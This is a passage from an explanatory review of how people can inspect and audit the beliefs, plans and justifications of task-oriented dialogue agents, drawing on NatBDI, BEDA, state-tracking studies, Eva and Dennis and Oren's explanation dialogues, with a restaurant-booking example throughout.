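Even when a written plan does apply, the explanation depends on a trained model. A person can read the belief and the context sentence, but the "true" that connects them comes from a neural network. For the scores above, this was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters that its developers had trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of labelled sentence pairs. Ichida and colleagues repeated the experiment with two smaller models and the same plans:

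| Inference model | Parameters | Accuracy on MultiNLI | Score, find | Score, melt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM | 22 million | 82.2% | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| BERT | 110 million | 84.6% | 0.84 | 0.33 |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 90.8% | 0.98 | 0.67 |

The difference of about six points in accuracy between BERT and RoBERTa-large corresponds to a doubling of the melting score. With nine variations, that is about three more successes, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But there is good reason to expect a large effect, because the agent breaks a task into subgoals and a wrong inference can stop it from reaching the later ones. If a task needs six correct plan selections in a row and each is right 95% of the time, the agent makes all six correctly about 74% of the time, compared with about 38% if each is right 85% of the time.

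When beliefs are written as sentences, anyone who understands English can check whether "the user asked about Thursday" entails "the user has confirmed Thursday". This gives them one advantage over someone inspecting an ordinary learned policy, because they can spot the model's error without knowing what caused it.

People may disagree about the right answer, though, because natural language inference is deliberately informal. In an example that Ichida and colleagues use, the premise is that airlines in a poll saw their costs grow, and the hypothesis is that some companies in the poll reported cost increases. Most readers would accept this inference, although a company can see its costs rise without reporting it. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls this approach "entailment by democracy" and objects that it gives no standard for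 judging whether an inference is correct. This is a practical problem for a booking agent. Most people might agree that a user who said "Thursday would be lovely" had confirmed Thursday, but the restaurant might still want a clearer yes before turning other guests away.

The model's answer can also change with the wording. *Semantic Sensitivities and Inconsistent Predictions* (Arakelyan, Liu and Augenstein, 2024) tested this on sentence pairs that inference models had labelled correctly. Another language model wrote five paraphrases of each hypothesis, and only those that the inference model itself judged equivalent to the original were kept. With RoBERTa-large trained on MultiNLI, at least one paraphrase changed the answer for 11.56% of the MultiNLI pairs, 14.98% of the pairs in SNLI, a similar collection, and between 35% and 45% of the pairs in a set designed to be difficult. Two people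 checked a sample of 100 paraphrases and considered 99% of them equivalent. *Evaluating Paraphrastic Robustness in Textual Entailment Models* (Verma, Lal and Van Durme, 2023) also found that models changed their predictions on 8–16% of paraphrased examples.

In NatBDI, the hypothesis is the plan context. A developer who rewords "you see a closed cupboard" as "there is a shut cupboard in front of you" may change when the agent uses the plan, even though a reviewer would see no difference in meaning. Terse wording may be especially risky. *CAVEWOMAN* (2026) tested an inference model on 70 pairs of equivalent sentences at each of three levels of compression. The model failed to recognise 2.9% of the pairs as equivalent at the mildest level, 28.6% at the next and 50.0% at the third. Shortening beliefs to save space could therefore make them harder for the agent to use, even if a person can still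 follow them.

High accuracy on MultiNLI is also weaker evidence of understanding than it seems. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed all nouns from the dataset's sentences and measured how much of a model's above-chance accuracy remained. RoBERTa-base, a smaller relative of the model in NatBDI, kept 72%. Its accuracy with the nouns was 87.8%, and random guessing gets a third of the answers right, so its accuracy without them was about 73%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis attribute this to shortcuts in the dataset, such as negative words that tend to appear in contradictory hypotheses.

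Plan contexts often differ only in their nouns, as in "you see a closed cupboard" and "you see a closed freezer". NatBDI's score of 0.98 on the easier task is better evidence that its model can distinguish objects, because an agent that confused them would often have failed, but the evidence covers only two tasks. A newer model would not necessarily remove the doubt. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested eight large language models, and the seven that answered directly also kept much more of their performance on MultiNLI than on the harder set. The exception was a model that reasoned before answering, which they tested on only 400 items per task.

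### What happens to old beliefs

After every action, NatBDI replaces its entire belief base with sentences from the new description, so old beliefs can't contradict new ones. When the agent opens the cupboard, for example, a sentence that the cupboard is open replaces the one about the closed door. Ichida and colleagues can replace every belief because ScienceWorld describes the full current state each time.

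If the restaurant agent replaced all of its beliefs after the user's second request, it would forget the restaurant. A dialogue agent whose beliefs are sentences would have to keep old ones and identify which of them the new ones cancel. A symbolic agent can detect that two values fill the same slot, but Ichida and colleagues acknowledge that with free sentences it is difficult to detect whether one belief overrides another. They propose a memory component as future work and note that the belief base could then keep growing, so the agent would also have to summarise or remove old information.

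Overwriting also affects later review. A manager who opens the belief base after a complaint will find only what the agent believed after its last step, so the sentence that allowed the disputed action may be gone. This is fairly easy to fix in NatBDI. Each belief state comes entirely from one description, so anyone who has saved the descriptions can reconstruct every past belief state by splitting them again. To find out which belief satisfied which context sentence, the reviewer would also need the model's answers, or the same version of the model to run again. If an agent accumulated beliefs instead, its past belief states would be harder to reconstruct, because an error in any earlier update could carry forward.

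### Sentences with probabilities attached

NatBDI's belief base holds only definite statements, but a designer can also attach probabilities to sentences. *BEDA* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this in a system for conversations where the right thing to say depends on what the other party knows.

BEDA starts with a list of sentences about the situation, each of which is either true or false. Two estimators take the conversation as input. For each sentence E, the first estimates P(E), the probability that E is true, and the second estimates P(KE), the probability that the other party knows E. These estimates limit what the agent may say. For an "alignment" act, which relies on common ground, both probabilities must be at least 1 − ε, where ε is a small tolerance. For an "adversarial" act, P(E) must be at least 1 − ε and P(KE) at most ε. A language model then turns an eligible sentence into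 a reply. Li and colleagues train only the estimators, not the language model.

For example, a restaurant agent might assign a probability of 0.97 to "the kitchen closes at 21:00" and 0.05 to the user knowing it. With ε set at 0.1, the sentence would qualify for an adversarial act because the user probably doesn't know it yet. A person could read the sentence, both estimates and the condition that made the sentence eligible.

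Li and colleagues tested the system in several games. In one, a keeper tries to mislead a burglar about which container holds a valuable object. In another, Mutual Friends, two agents cooperate to find the one friend they have in common. The comparison included agents without belief estimates and agents with random ones. Some of the success rates were:

| Game and language model | No beliefs | Random beliefs | Estimated beliefs |
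|---|---|---|---|
| Keeper and burglar, GPT-4.1-nano | 52.7% | 59.3% | 73.3% |
| Keeper and burglar, Qwen2.5-14B | 80.2% | 80.9% | 92.7% |
| Mutual Friends, GPT-4 | 75.0% | 75.1% | 82.5% |
| Mutual Friends, GPT-4o-mini | 68.8% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Mutual Friends, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.3% | 15.9% | 31.9% |

The runs with random beliefs are the most informative for inspection. If the selected sentences had no effect on the language model, random and estimated beliefs should have led to similar results. Every model did better with estimated beliefs than with random ones in these two games, so the beliefs evidently influenced the conversations. Beliefs did not always help, however, since Qwen2.5-7B did slightly better in Mutual Friends without them. A difference in success rates also does not show that a particular belief produced a particular reply.

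How an agent uses its beliefs may matter as much as their accuracy. MindDial, an earlier system, also estimates beliefs but puts all of them in the prompt instead of selecting some. With GPT-4, it succeeded in 76.0% of the Mutual Friends games, compared with 82.5% for BEDA. The systems may differ in other ways, but the result fits the office-task experiments described earlier, in which enforced restrictions worked much better than information in the prompt.

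The parts of BEDA that come before and after the readable sentences are still opaque. Its estimators are neural networks, with an accuracy of 89.02% in the burglar game, 90.13% in Mutual Friends and 74.44% in a negotiation over camping supplies. The language model can also add claims to the sentence it receives. In one burglar game that Li and colleagues print, the keeper calls a container "the safer choice", which is not in the list of beliefs. BEDA is also limited to that list, which Li and colleagues supplied in advance. A restaurant agent that worked this way would have no belief about a user's nut allergy unless somebody had included one.

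### A readable state for a simulated user

The user, too, can have a readable set of beliefs, desires and intentions. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition*, give one to a simulated user, which they use to train dialogue agents in emotional support, persuasion to donate and price negotiation.

The simulated user has at most four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a description and a strength between 0 and 4. When the agent tries to influence the user, a language model proposes how these should change, and fixed rules limit the change. For example, a belief's strength can move by up to 1.0 if the user carefully considers a claim and accepts it, but by at most 0.4 if the user rejects it. A developer can therefore look at a training conversation and see which belief shifted after a given remark.

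The trained agent's policy never receives this state, only the conversation and the task information available to its role. During training, a separate network called the critic uses the state to estimate how well a conversation is likely to end, and those estimates help adjust the policy. When Ma and colleagues withheld the state from the critic, the average result fell from 0.624 to 0.605 in emotional support, from 0.460 to 0.440 in persuasion and from 0.491 to 0.477 in negotiation. These drops are small. The one in persuasion amounts to two conversations, since each of the 100 test conversations scored either 0 or 1.

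The work therefore adds a readable user state to training but not to the finished agent. A person reviewing a conversation with a real customer would have no record of that state, and Ma and colleagues warn against treating their representations as reliable estimates of what real users think. The reviewer could still read the strategy label that the policy writes at each turn, such as "inquire" or "propose-price" in negotiation, before it writes an utterance that is supposed to carry out that strategy. Much like a dialogue act, the label identifies the kind of move the agent selected, but it doesn't include a belief about the customer that would explain the selection.

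## How does a person check one reply against the agent's beliefs?

A label such as "propose-price" shows a reviewer which move an agent chose. To check a reply, the reviewer also needs to see what the agent believed at the time, what it looked up and what it did afterwards. A developer has to save this information during the conversation because the program may overwrite much of it at the next turn.

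### What to record at each turn

If nothing had gone wrong, a full record of the booking turn in the restaurant example might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's words | "A table for four on Thursday at 19:00, please" |
| Beliefs before | restaurant = Da Marco, food = Italian, price = cheap, area = centre |
| Beliefs after | The same, plus people = 4, day = Thursday, time = 19:00 |
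| Source of each new belief | "for four", "on Thursday", "at 19:00" |
| Database results | Two free tables on Thursday at 19:00 |
| Dialogue act | *book(day = Thursday, time = 19:00, people = 4)* |
| Booking call and response | Request for Thursday at 19:00, accepted |
| Final sentence | "Your table for four is booked for Thursday at 19:00." |

The two lists of beliefs are easier to read if the program also marks the differences. In *TRACER*, Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026) define a change set, Δₜ = {s : bₜ(s) ≠ bₜ₋₁(s)}, where bₜ(s) is the value of slot s at turn t. In the example, this set contains the party size, the day and the time. Their system uses such changes to predict, partway through a conversation, whether the conversation will fail. It also counts a conflict when a new value replaces an old one and the user's words are far from the old value in meaning. A conflict marks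 a turn worth reading, but it may not be an error. In one of their examples, the user has changed their mind about the area of a hotel.

The source of a belief is often in an earlier turn. Zhu, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *GEM*, trained a network to identify the relevant slots in MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 conversations between people about hotels, restaurants, trains and similar services. The network was right on 50.08% of turns when given only the current turn and on 72.15% when given the full conversation. The source can also be something the agent said. If the agent suggests Da Marco and the user answers "yes, that one", the name comes from the agent's sentence.

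The agent that Teng and colleagues built already keeps much of this record. At each turn, it adds the topic, the belief state, the detailed database results, the act and the reply to the model's next input. A developer would still want a separate log, because the program drops the oldest turns when a conversation gets too long for the model. The log should also show which turns were still in the model's input.

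A reviewer should also see the model's raw output. When Teng and colleagues' program can't parse what the model wrote, it substitutes an empty structure and continues. A reviewer who saw only that structure might conclude that the agent had understood nothing, when the model had written the right values but left out a bracket. Teng and colleagues keep the original text for this reason, although they found such failures infrequent.

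### Tracing the wrong Tuesday

Suppose the user clearly asked for Thursday. Each row of the next table describes one fault and shows which day a reviewer would find in each part of the record.

| Fault | Beliefs | Act | Booking call | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong belief | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Wrong act | Thursday | Tuesday | Tuesday | Tuesday |
| Wrong sentence | Thursday | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday |
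| Wrong booking call | Thursday | Thursday | Tuesday | Thursday |

The reviewer reads from left to right and stops at the first Tuesday.

If the belief is wrong, the reviewer next checks its source. Suppose the agent believes the day is Tuesday, but the user wanted Thursday. If the belief links to "on Tuesday" in the transcript, the speech recogniser got the day wrong, which the reviewer can confirm only from the audio. If the transcript has "Thursday" but the change set doesn't include the day, the tracker failed to replace an older Tuesday. If the change set includes the day and the belief links to "on Thursday", the understanding component extracted the wrong day from a correct transcript.

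If the belief is right and the act is wrong, the database results may show that Thursday was full, in which case the policy probably switched to another evening without asking. If there were free tables on Thursday, the record shows that the fault is in the policy, but not what caused it. To find that out, someone would have to experiment, for example by changing a belief and running the policy again.

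A reply may conflict with the agent's beliefs because the agent relied on something the user said earlier and has since changed. In *Lost with a Map*, Dokme and Heck (2026) studied language models that write database queries directly from the conversation, with no explicit belief state. The models sometimes used outdated values. Hiding the outdated words and having the model write the query again repaired 17 of 28 such errors in a Qwen model and 47 of 121 in a Llama model. Hiding random or unrelated words repaired only 7–11%. A policy that reads the raw conversation could make the same mistake even if the agent's belief state were up to date.

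If only the sentence is wrong, the restaurant is holding a table for Thursday, and the agent needs to send a correction rather than make another booking. *Show Us the Way* (2020) prints a log that exposes this kind of fault by listing, beside each sentence, the act the speaker intended and the act the listener's understanding component extracted. The log includes the user's intended acts because both speakers were programs. With a real user, a developer can still run the agent's sentence through the understanding component and compare the day it extracts with the day in the agent's intended act.

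A wrong booking call is the most dangerous of these faults for the diners, because the reply looks perfect and nobody has reason to complain until the four of them arrive on Thursday. The conversation and the beliefs would not reveal the fault, so the reviewer needs to see the values that the program actually sent in the call. The program could also compare those values with the act before sending them, which requires no trained component.

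### Beliefs that should be there

A person checking a belief state usually compares each entry with the conversation. This catches false entries, such as the wrong day, but not missing ones. The reviewer can find those only by starting from what the user said and looking for each detail in the belief state.

Suppose the tracker had lost *area = centre*, and the agent booked a cheap Italian restaurant for the right day, time and party size, but on the edge of town. Every stored belief would still be true, and the reply would agree with all of them.

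Such omissions are common. In *Know Your Mistakes*, Dey, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to write out the belief state. With a Llama model, 23.72% of turns had at least one missing slot, and 12.17% had at least one slot that the user had never mentioned. With a Gemma model, the figures were 28.84% and 6.35%. Confidence scores help little with missing slots, because they apply only to what the model wrote.

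Nourbakhsh and colleagues compute a coverage rate, the share of required slots that have a value. If a booking requires a restaurant, a day, a time and a party size, and the day is missing, the rate is 3/4. A missing day would lower the rate, but a missing area would not, because the booking doesn't require one. A low rate is normal early in a conversation.

An empty slot is also ambiguous. The user may not have mentioned the detail, may have no preference, or may have stated one that the agent missed. MultiWOZ marks the absence of a preference as "dontcare", but trackers can miss that too. Dey and colleagues print a conversation in which a user looking for a theatre is not concerned about the area, and the model leaves out the area slot.

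Links between beliefs and their source words can make omissions easier to find. If the log highlights every phrase that led to a belief, a phrase the agent missed, such as "in the centre", will be left unhighlighted. So will "one of us uses a wheelchair" if the developer never defined a slot for it. Somebody still has to read the unhighlighted text, most of which will be greetings and filler.

### Right beliefs with a bad result

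An agent can also record everything correctly and still serve the user badly. Dokme and Heck tested this by replacing the queries of five language models with queries that a program built from the true state of the conversation. The share of exactly correct queries rose from 31.8% to 98.3%, but the share of successful conversations rose only from 27.2% to 42.3%.

More than half of the conversations therefore failed even though the database searches almost always used the right details. The experiment left the model's choice of topic and everything after the query unchanged. An agent might find the right restaurant and then not give the user the phone number they asked for. Some failures may also have come from the simulated user's understanding component. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect may differ in size for larger models.

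Dokme and Heck also examined details that the models had left out of their queries. They classified 197 of the Qwen model's 687 omissions as cases where its internal signals indicated that the slot was active and no wrong value was more probable than the right one. When they supplied only the name of the missing slot, the model filled in the correct value in 93.4% of these cases. The same step repaired 48.6% of the corresponding cases for the Llama model. So at least some of the time, the information was available to the model but didn't reach the query.

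Wrong beliefs are often harmless. For *AuGPT* (2021), experts who knew the system's architecture examined 130 conversations and traced each error to a component. They found 30 belief-state errors, which caused 10 failed conversations, and 21 policy errors, which caused 2. The experts held the conversations themselves and probably tried harder than ordinary users to rescue them, so these failure counts may be low. A reviewer who finds a false belief has to check that it affected the reply before treating it as the cause of a problem.

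### How often the whole belief state is right

Researchers usually measure state tracking by joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the belief state has no wrong, missing or extra slots. If an agent tracks five slots and gets each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, its joint goal accuracy is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. With ten slots, it is about 74%.

The measure also depends on when a mistake happens. If a tracker stores the wrong day at the third of eight turns and never corrects it, only two turns count as right, for a score of 25%. The same mistake at the last turn gives 87.5%. *Efficient Dialogue State Tracking by Selectively Overwriting Memory* (2019) reports that one tracker scored 53.01% when it built on its own previous state and 81.00% when it received the correct previous state each time. The turn for a reviewer to examine is therefore the first one where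 the state went wrong, since later turns may only have inherited the error.

The measure is too lenient in some respects. *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis* (2020) points out that the tracker usually reads the agent's lines from the dataset, which are correct even when the tracker is wrong. If the tracker stores Tuesday and the next line in the dataset confirms Thursday, the tracker has a chance to correct its mistake. In use, it wouldn't have that chance, because the agent would have confirmed Tuesday. Teng and colleagues' agent scored 58.68% when it used its own earlier acts and replies, and 60.76% when it used the correct ones.

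The reference answers also contain errors. According to *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026), version 2.1 of MultiWOZ corrected the states at more than 40% of turns, and later versions corrected more. Scores on different versions are therefore hard to compare. Lin (2025), in *Beyond More Context*, lists the tracker D3ST at 58.60% on version 2.0 and 75.90% on version 2.4.

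With those reservations, these are some of the figures that papers from 2025 and 2026 report:

| System | MultiWOZ version | Joint goal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, trained on several dialogue datasets (Teng and colleagues) | 2.1 | 58.68% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted with examples (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.2 | 38.43% |
| GEM: small trained models that find the slots, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the values (Zhu and colleagues) | 2.2 | 65.19% |
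| GPT-4o, prompted without examples (cited by Dey and colleagues) | 2.4 | 36.10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained, with automatic correction (Dey and colleagues) | 2.4 | 70.51% |
| "ChatGPT-4o" (listed by Lin) | 2.4 | 83.20% |

The two GPT-4o figures are 47 points apart on the same version of the data. Differences in prompting, examples or scoring may explain the gap, and Lin's paper is a preprint by a single researcher, so the higher figure needs confirmation. Dey and colleagues also mention trackers reaching around 80% with extra synthetic training data. The leading language models of late 2026 are newer than those in the table and may do better.

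When 70% of belief states fully match the reference, a reviewer who opens one at a random turn has about a 30% chance of finding a disagreement. Individual entries are much more reliable. Dey and colleagues' best system had a slot-level F1 score of 96.51, which combines the share of recorded slots that are right with the share of true slots that the system found. A restaurant agent with five slots also has an easier task than a MultiWOZ tracker with 30.

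### Flagging doubtful slots and asking the user

Dey and colleagues wanted an agent to detect its own tracking errors before a user relied on them, so they added a classifier to the language model that writes the belief state. The classifier uses the model's internal representation at the end of the conversation so far to estimate the probability that each possible slot belongs in the state. Because it scores every slot, it can flag one that the model left out.

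The classifier and the language model were trained together. The loss, which training tries to minimise, was the usual loss for generating text plus λ times the classifier's loss, and a λ of 0.25 worked best on MultiWOZ. The program compares the classifier's probabilities with the state the language model wrote. On MultiWOZ, it flags a recorded slot as doubtful if its probability is below 0.1, and an unrecorded slot as probably missing if its probability is at least 0.5. In one example, a user wanted a park in the centre of town, but the model recorded only the park. The program flagged the area as probably missing because the classifier gave it a probability of 0.81.

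The agent can correct a flagged slot itself or ask the user to confirm it. To correct the state, it can delete a doubtful slot, or give the model the name of a missing slot and let it fill in the value. Dey and colleagues call a turn that asks for confirmation a friction turn, because it deliberately slows the conversation so that the user doesn't accept a mistake without thinking.

They tested three models on MultiWOZ 2.4, with 999 test conversations and 7,368 turns. The joint goal accuracies were:

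| Model | No classifier | Trained with classifier | Self-corrected | Confirmed by user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.34% | 67.13% | 70.51% | 70.78% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.86% | 68.58% | 69.84% | 70.21% |
| Gemma 7B | 62.12% | 65.05% | 66.27% | 66.32% |

Training with the classifier improved the states by almost three points before the program corrected anything. There was less room to improve on Snips, a dataset of standalone requests. The Llama model went from 92.43% to 93.57% with the classifier and to 93.71% with self-correction.

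A correction can also make a correct state wrong. One user had asked for a train on Tuesday after 15:15, and the agent had offered one from Cambridge. The classifier gave the departure station a probability of 0.75, so the program wrongly added Cambridge to the state. With a lower threshold, the program finds more missing slots but also adds more that don't belong. At the chosen threshold of 0.5, it filled in missing slots at 7.5% of turns. Conversations have about seven turns, so an agent that asked the user about missing slots instead would do so in roughly every other conversation.

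The method would probably not catch the wrong Tuesday. The classifier estimates whether a slot belongs in the state, and the user did mention a day, so a high probability for that slot would be correct whichever day the model had stored. Dey and colleagues consider wrong values a minor concern because trained models usually get values right, but some errors remain. After self-correction, the Llama model's state was wrong at 29.49% of turns, and at most 27.27% of turns had a missing or extra slot, so at least 2% of turns were wrong only because of a value.

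GPT-4o mini, another language model, simulated the users who confirmed the slots. It received the conversation and a flagged slot with its value, and had to agree or disagree that the user had mentioned it. Dey and colleagues argue that a real, cooperative user would do even better, which is plausible for someone who knows what they want and reads the question carefully. But their simulation already assumed a cooperative user, and the problem they set out to solve is that people accept an agent's mistakes too readily. A study with people is needed to find out whether they would catch the errors in a confirmation question. The experiment also stopped at the belief state, without generating replies or making bookings, so it doesn't show how many more users would have got the table they asked for.

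## How is a justification produced when a plan chose the reply?

A confirmation question lets the user catch a wrong belief before the agent acts on it. If the user misses it, they can still ask afterwards why the agent booked Tuesday. A plan-based agent has an advantage in answering because the plan that led to the booking already contains most of the explanation. *Back to the Future for Dialogue Research* (2018), a position paper, argues that a plan-based dialogue system should be able to answer "why did you say that?" because the plan behind each utterance shows what the utterance was intended to achieve.

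### From a plan to a sentence

Suppose a developer wrote the booking plan with variables, which the agent fills in when it compares the plan context with its beliefs:

| Part of the plan | As written | As used for the wrong booking |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Reserve a table for the user | The same |
| Context | *requested(restaurant, R)* | *requested(restaurant, da_marco)* |
| | *requested(day, D)* | *requested(day, tuesday)* |
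| | *requested(time, T)* | *requested(time, 19:00)* |
| | *requested(people, N)* | *requested(people, 4)* |
| Step | *book(R, D, T, N)* | *book(da_marco, tuesday, 19:00, 4)* |

To justify the booking, a program can do the following:

1. Find the dialogue act in the log, and the plan that included it.
2. Look up the goal for which the agent selected that plan.
3. Collect the belief that met each condition in the context.
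4. Insert all of this into a template: "I did A because I was pursuing G and believed C."

Putting the goal and the beliefs into ordinary phrases gives this justification: "I booked a table for Tuesday because I was trying to reserve one for you and believed that you wanted Da Marco, on Tuesday, at 19:00, for four people." A user who had asked for Thursday would see the mistake straight away.

The beliefs have to come from the log for that turn. If the program used the agent's current beliefs after the user had corrected the day, the agent would say it booked Tuesday because it believed the user wanted Thursday.

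The agent can use this plan only if it has a belief about the day, because the plan's context requires one. The plan also takes the day of the booking from that belief. If the belief changed to Thursday, the plan would still be available, but the booking would move to Thursday. "Why did you book a table?" and "Why Tuesday?" therefore need different answers, and the second can be much shorter, such as "Because I believed you wanted Tuesday."

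Conditions with a "not" need careful wording. *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2022) uses a small BDI language in which "not b" holds whenever b is missing from the belief base. A restaurant agent might have a plan for switching to another evening, with *not free(thursday)* in its context. That condition would hold if Thursday were full, but also if the agent had never checked. A template that turned it into "I believed Thursday was full" could therefore give a false reason, while "I had no record of a free table on Thursday" would be faithful in both cases.

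### Why the agent did not do something else

People often ask about what the agent failed to do. If the user wants to know why the agent didn't ask which day they wanted, the program can look up every plan that includes that question and find out what kept the agent from using it. The answer depends on what it finds:

| User's question | What the program finds | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| "Why didn't you put me on a waiting list?" | No plan includes this act | "I have no plan for waiting lists." |
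| "Why didn't you ask which day?" | A condition failed | "I already believed that you wanted Tuesday." |
| "Why didn't you confirm the day?" | The plan was available but had a lower priority | "Booking has priority over confirming." |
| "Why didn't you confirm the day?" | Both plans were available and had the same priority | Neither beliefs nor priorities explain the choice |

In Dennis and Oren's language, the agent chooses at random between available plans of equal priority. An honest answer to the last question would then be that the agent could have chosen another of those plans.

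When several plans could have led to the missing act, one failed condition is not enough for an answer. Let C(p) be the context of plan p and B the belief state. The failed conditions are

F(p) = {c in C(p) : B ⊭ c}

and the plan is available only if F(p) is empty. Suppose the restaurant agent has one plan that offers the terrace in dry weather and another that offers it to anyone who asks to sit outside. It is raining and the user has not asked. To explain why neither plan applied, the agent has to mention both facts: "I didn't offer the terrace because it was raining and you hadn't asked to sit outside." But to get the offer, the user only has to change one of them, by asking. If the second plan also required a party of six or fewer, and ten people were coming, asking would not be enough. The most practical answer therefore takes the plan with the fewest failed conditions, or the one whose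 conditions the user can actually change, and names all of them.

### How far up the plan to go

The goal cited in a justification is often a step towards another goal. If the agent asks how many people are coming and the user asks why, the agent could reply that it wants to know the number. This answer would be faithful but unhelpful.

*Eva* (Cohen and Galescu, 2023) describes a dialogue system that deals with this problem by reasoning about what the user already believes. The system's developers describe the rules of the domain and the available actions, with their conditions and effects, but don't write a finished plan for the conversation. During the conversation, Eva infers what the user is trying to do, looks for obstacles and plans ways around them. It can also plan to ask the user a question.

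Eva stores its goals with the reasons for them. In its logic, pgoal(X, P, Q) means that agent X is committed to making P true, relative to Q, where Q is typically the reason X adopted the goal. The agent keeps the goal until it believes that P is true or can never be true, or until it no longer believes Q. If the user stops wanting an appointment, for example, Eva can also drop the goals that depended on it, such as finding out which date the user prefers. The links between goals therefore control what Eva does as well as what it says about itself. This is good evidence that reasons taken from those links are faithful, and a separate program that wrote explanations afterwards would not provide it.

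In one of Cohen and Galescu's dialogues, a user asks whether there are any covid vaccination centres nearby. Eva finds one and gives directions. It infers that the user probably wants to be vaccinated there but asks to make sure, which it does whenever the probability it assigns to such an inference is below 0.6. It then checks with the centre that vaccine is available and asks the user's age. The user asks why. Three goals lie on the path from that question to the top of the plan:

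| Goal | Would it be a useful reason? |
|---|---|
| Eva knows the user's age | No, the question makes this obvious |
| Eva knows whether the user is eligible for the vaccine | Yes |
| The user is vaccinated | No, the user already knows that they want this |

Eva looks for the lowest goal whose content the user does not already believe, and replies that it needs to determine whether the user is eligible. It then apologises and asks for the user's age again. The user is 45, and the rules require younger people to be essential workers, so Eva asks about the user's occupation. When the user again asks why, Eva replies that it needs to determine whether they are an essential worker. The user gets one more step of the reasoning each time, instead of hearing the entire eligibility rule at the start.

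The eligibility goal also shows how Eva avoids the mistake with Thursday. Its logic defines knowing whether something is true as

knowif(X, P) = bel(X, P) ∨ bel(X, ¬P)

so X has to believe either P or its opposite. If Eva can't prove that the user is eligible, it does not conclude that they are ineligible. It has a gap in its beliefs, and the gap is what gives it a reason to ask.

Eva sometimes explains itself before anyone asks. For example, it can tell a user that it must identify their phone before it can help them file a claim. It leaves out conditions that everyone knows, such as having to be at the vaccination centre to get the injection. When a necessary condition is false, Eva tells the user which one, for instance that no tickets are left, and abandons the goals that depended on it.

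These justifications depend on an accurate picture of the user. If Eva wrongly assumed that the user knew about the eligibility check, it would skip that goal and might say that it asked their age because they wanted to be vaccinated. That reason would be true but would still puzzle the user. Cohen and Galescu acknowledge that a proper solution would need a theory of what is obvious to a listener. Having plans isn't enough either. They note that COGENT, another planning-based system, can justify its answers but can't respond to "why do you ask?", although they think developers could extend it to do so.

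Eva's reasons also leave out some causes of its questions. Eva usually has several intentions it could act on next, and it picks one by a fixed order: expressions of rapport first, then confirmations, information on the current topic, repeated questions, information on a new topic, and finally a single new question or request. The path through the goals explains why Eva wants to know the user's age, but not why it asks at that moment. The reasons also depend on a neural network that translates the user's words into logical formulas. If the translation is wrong, Eva can report its plan faithfully even though the plan addresses a problem the user doesn't have.

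Cohen and Galescu report no comparative evaluation, which they consider "premature". They offer Eva as proof that a system can do this kind of reasoning in real time, and provide example dialogues. This evidence doesn't show how often Eva's reasons would satisfy a user, or how much work it would take to describe a new domain well enough.

Wahde and Virgolin compared DAISY, their transparent dialogue manager, with two systems based on deep neural networks. DAISY works through explicit steps and can list the ones that led to its answer. On two collections of task-oriented dialogues, it retrieved the items users wanted with higher precision but lower recall than the neural systems, meaning that a larger share of what it returned was right but it missed more of what it should have found. A restaurant might accept that trade-off, since users can rephrase a request that the agent missed but may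 not notice that it has chosen the wrong restaurant. The comparison measured only retrieval, so it doesn't show whether the listed steps helped anyone find a mistake.

### Finding the point of disagreement

Dennis and Oren's method traces an action down to the plan, the beliefs and the events that produced it. Moving up through the goals doesn't help with the wrong Tuesday, because the user and the agent agree that the user wants a table and disagree about the day.

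Their method involves two parties, each with a trace, a list of the beliefs, plans, actions and incoming events at every point in time. One trace can be the agent's own. The other represents what the second party thinks happened, or should have happened. The dialogue begins when one party asks why the agent did or didn't perform an action, and a few rules determine what may come next:

- The reason for an action is the plan that included it.
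- The reason for using a plan is that the beliefs in its context held.
- The reason for a belief is either an event that the agent perceived or an earlier plan that added the belief.

After each answer, the other party can accept it, ask for a further reason or put forward a competing plan or belief.

Suppose the restaurant's manager expected a booking for Thursday and asks the agent why it didn't make one. The agent asks why the manager expected it, and the manager cites the booking plan. They agree about the restaurant, the time and the number of people, but the manager thinks the agent believed the day was Thursday. The agent says it didn't and, when asked why not, cites the event of the speech recogniser returning "Tuesday". The explanation ends there because that event came from outside the agent's reasoning.

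A dialogue can also end by identifying a plan that one party didn't know about, or a priority on which they differ. Dennis and Oren give the example of a robot that inspects a storage site. The human expected it to inspect a wall, but it inspected some barrels. Both inspections were due, but the human thought the wall had priority, while the robot's program ranked the two equally. Someone who read only the robot's beliefs would not have found this, because the two parties did not disagree about the facts.

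Dennis and Oren prove that every such dialogue ends, because each new reason either closes a line of questioning or refers to an earlier time, and the trace has a beginning. They also prove that if the parties disagree about an action, some sequence of questions will lead to a plan, priority or event on which they differ. The number of moves grows at most in proportion to g × T × k, where g is the number of conditions in a plan context, T the number of time points and k the number of plans. With 4 conditions, 30 time points and 20 plans, that product is 2,400. A computer can easily handle a dialogue of that length, but it is far too long for a restaurant manager to work through.

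Dennis and Oren's remedy is to ask for reasons only where the parties disagree. In the restaurant example, the manager would not ask why the agent believed the party was four. Dennis and Oren say that without this strategy, their program produces many dialogues with seemingly pointless digressions, and that they picked the printed examples because those made sense to a human reader.

The proofs assume that both parties apply the rules of the BDI program correctly. This was true in the tests, where both parties were software agents and one was labelled "human". A real person can forget a belief or misapply a priority, and Dennis and Oren leave that to future work. A diner also has no list of plans to compare with the agent's. The method looks more useful for developers, who know what the program should have done, unless another component can infer a diner's expectations from their complaint.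 One dialogue may find only one of several disagreements, so the parties have to update their traces and start again.

### Reasons that people can dispute

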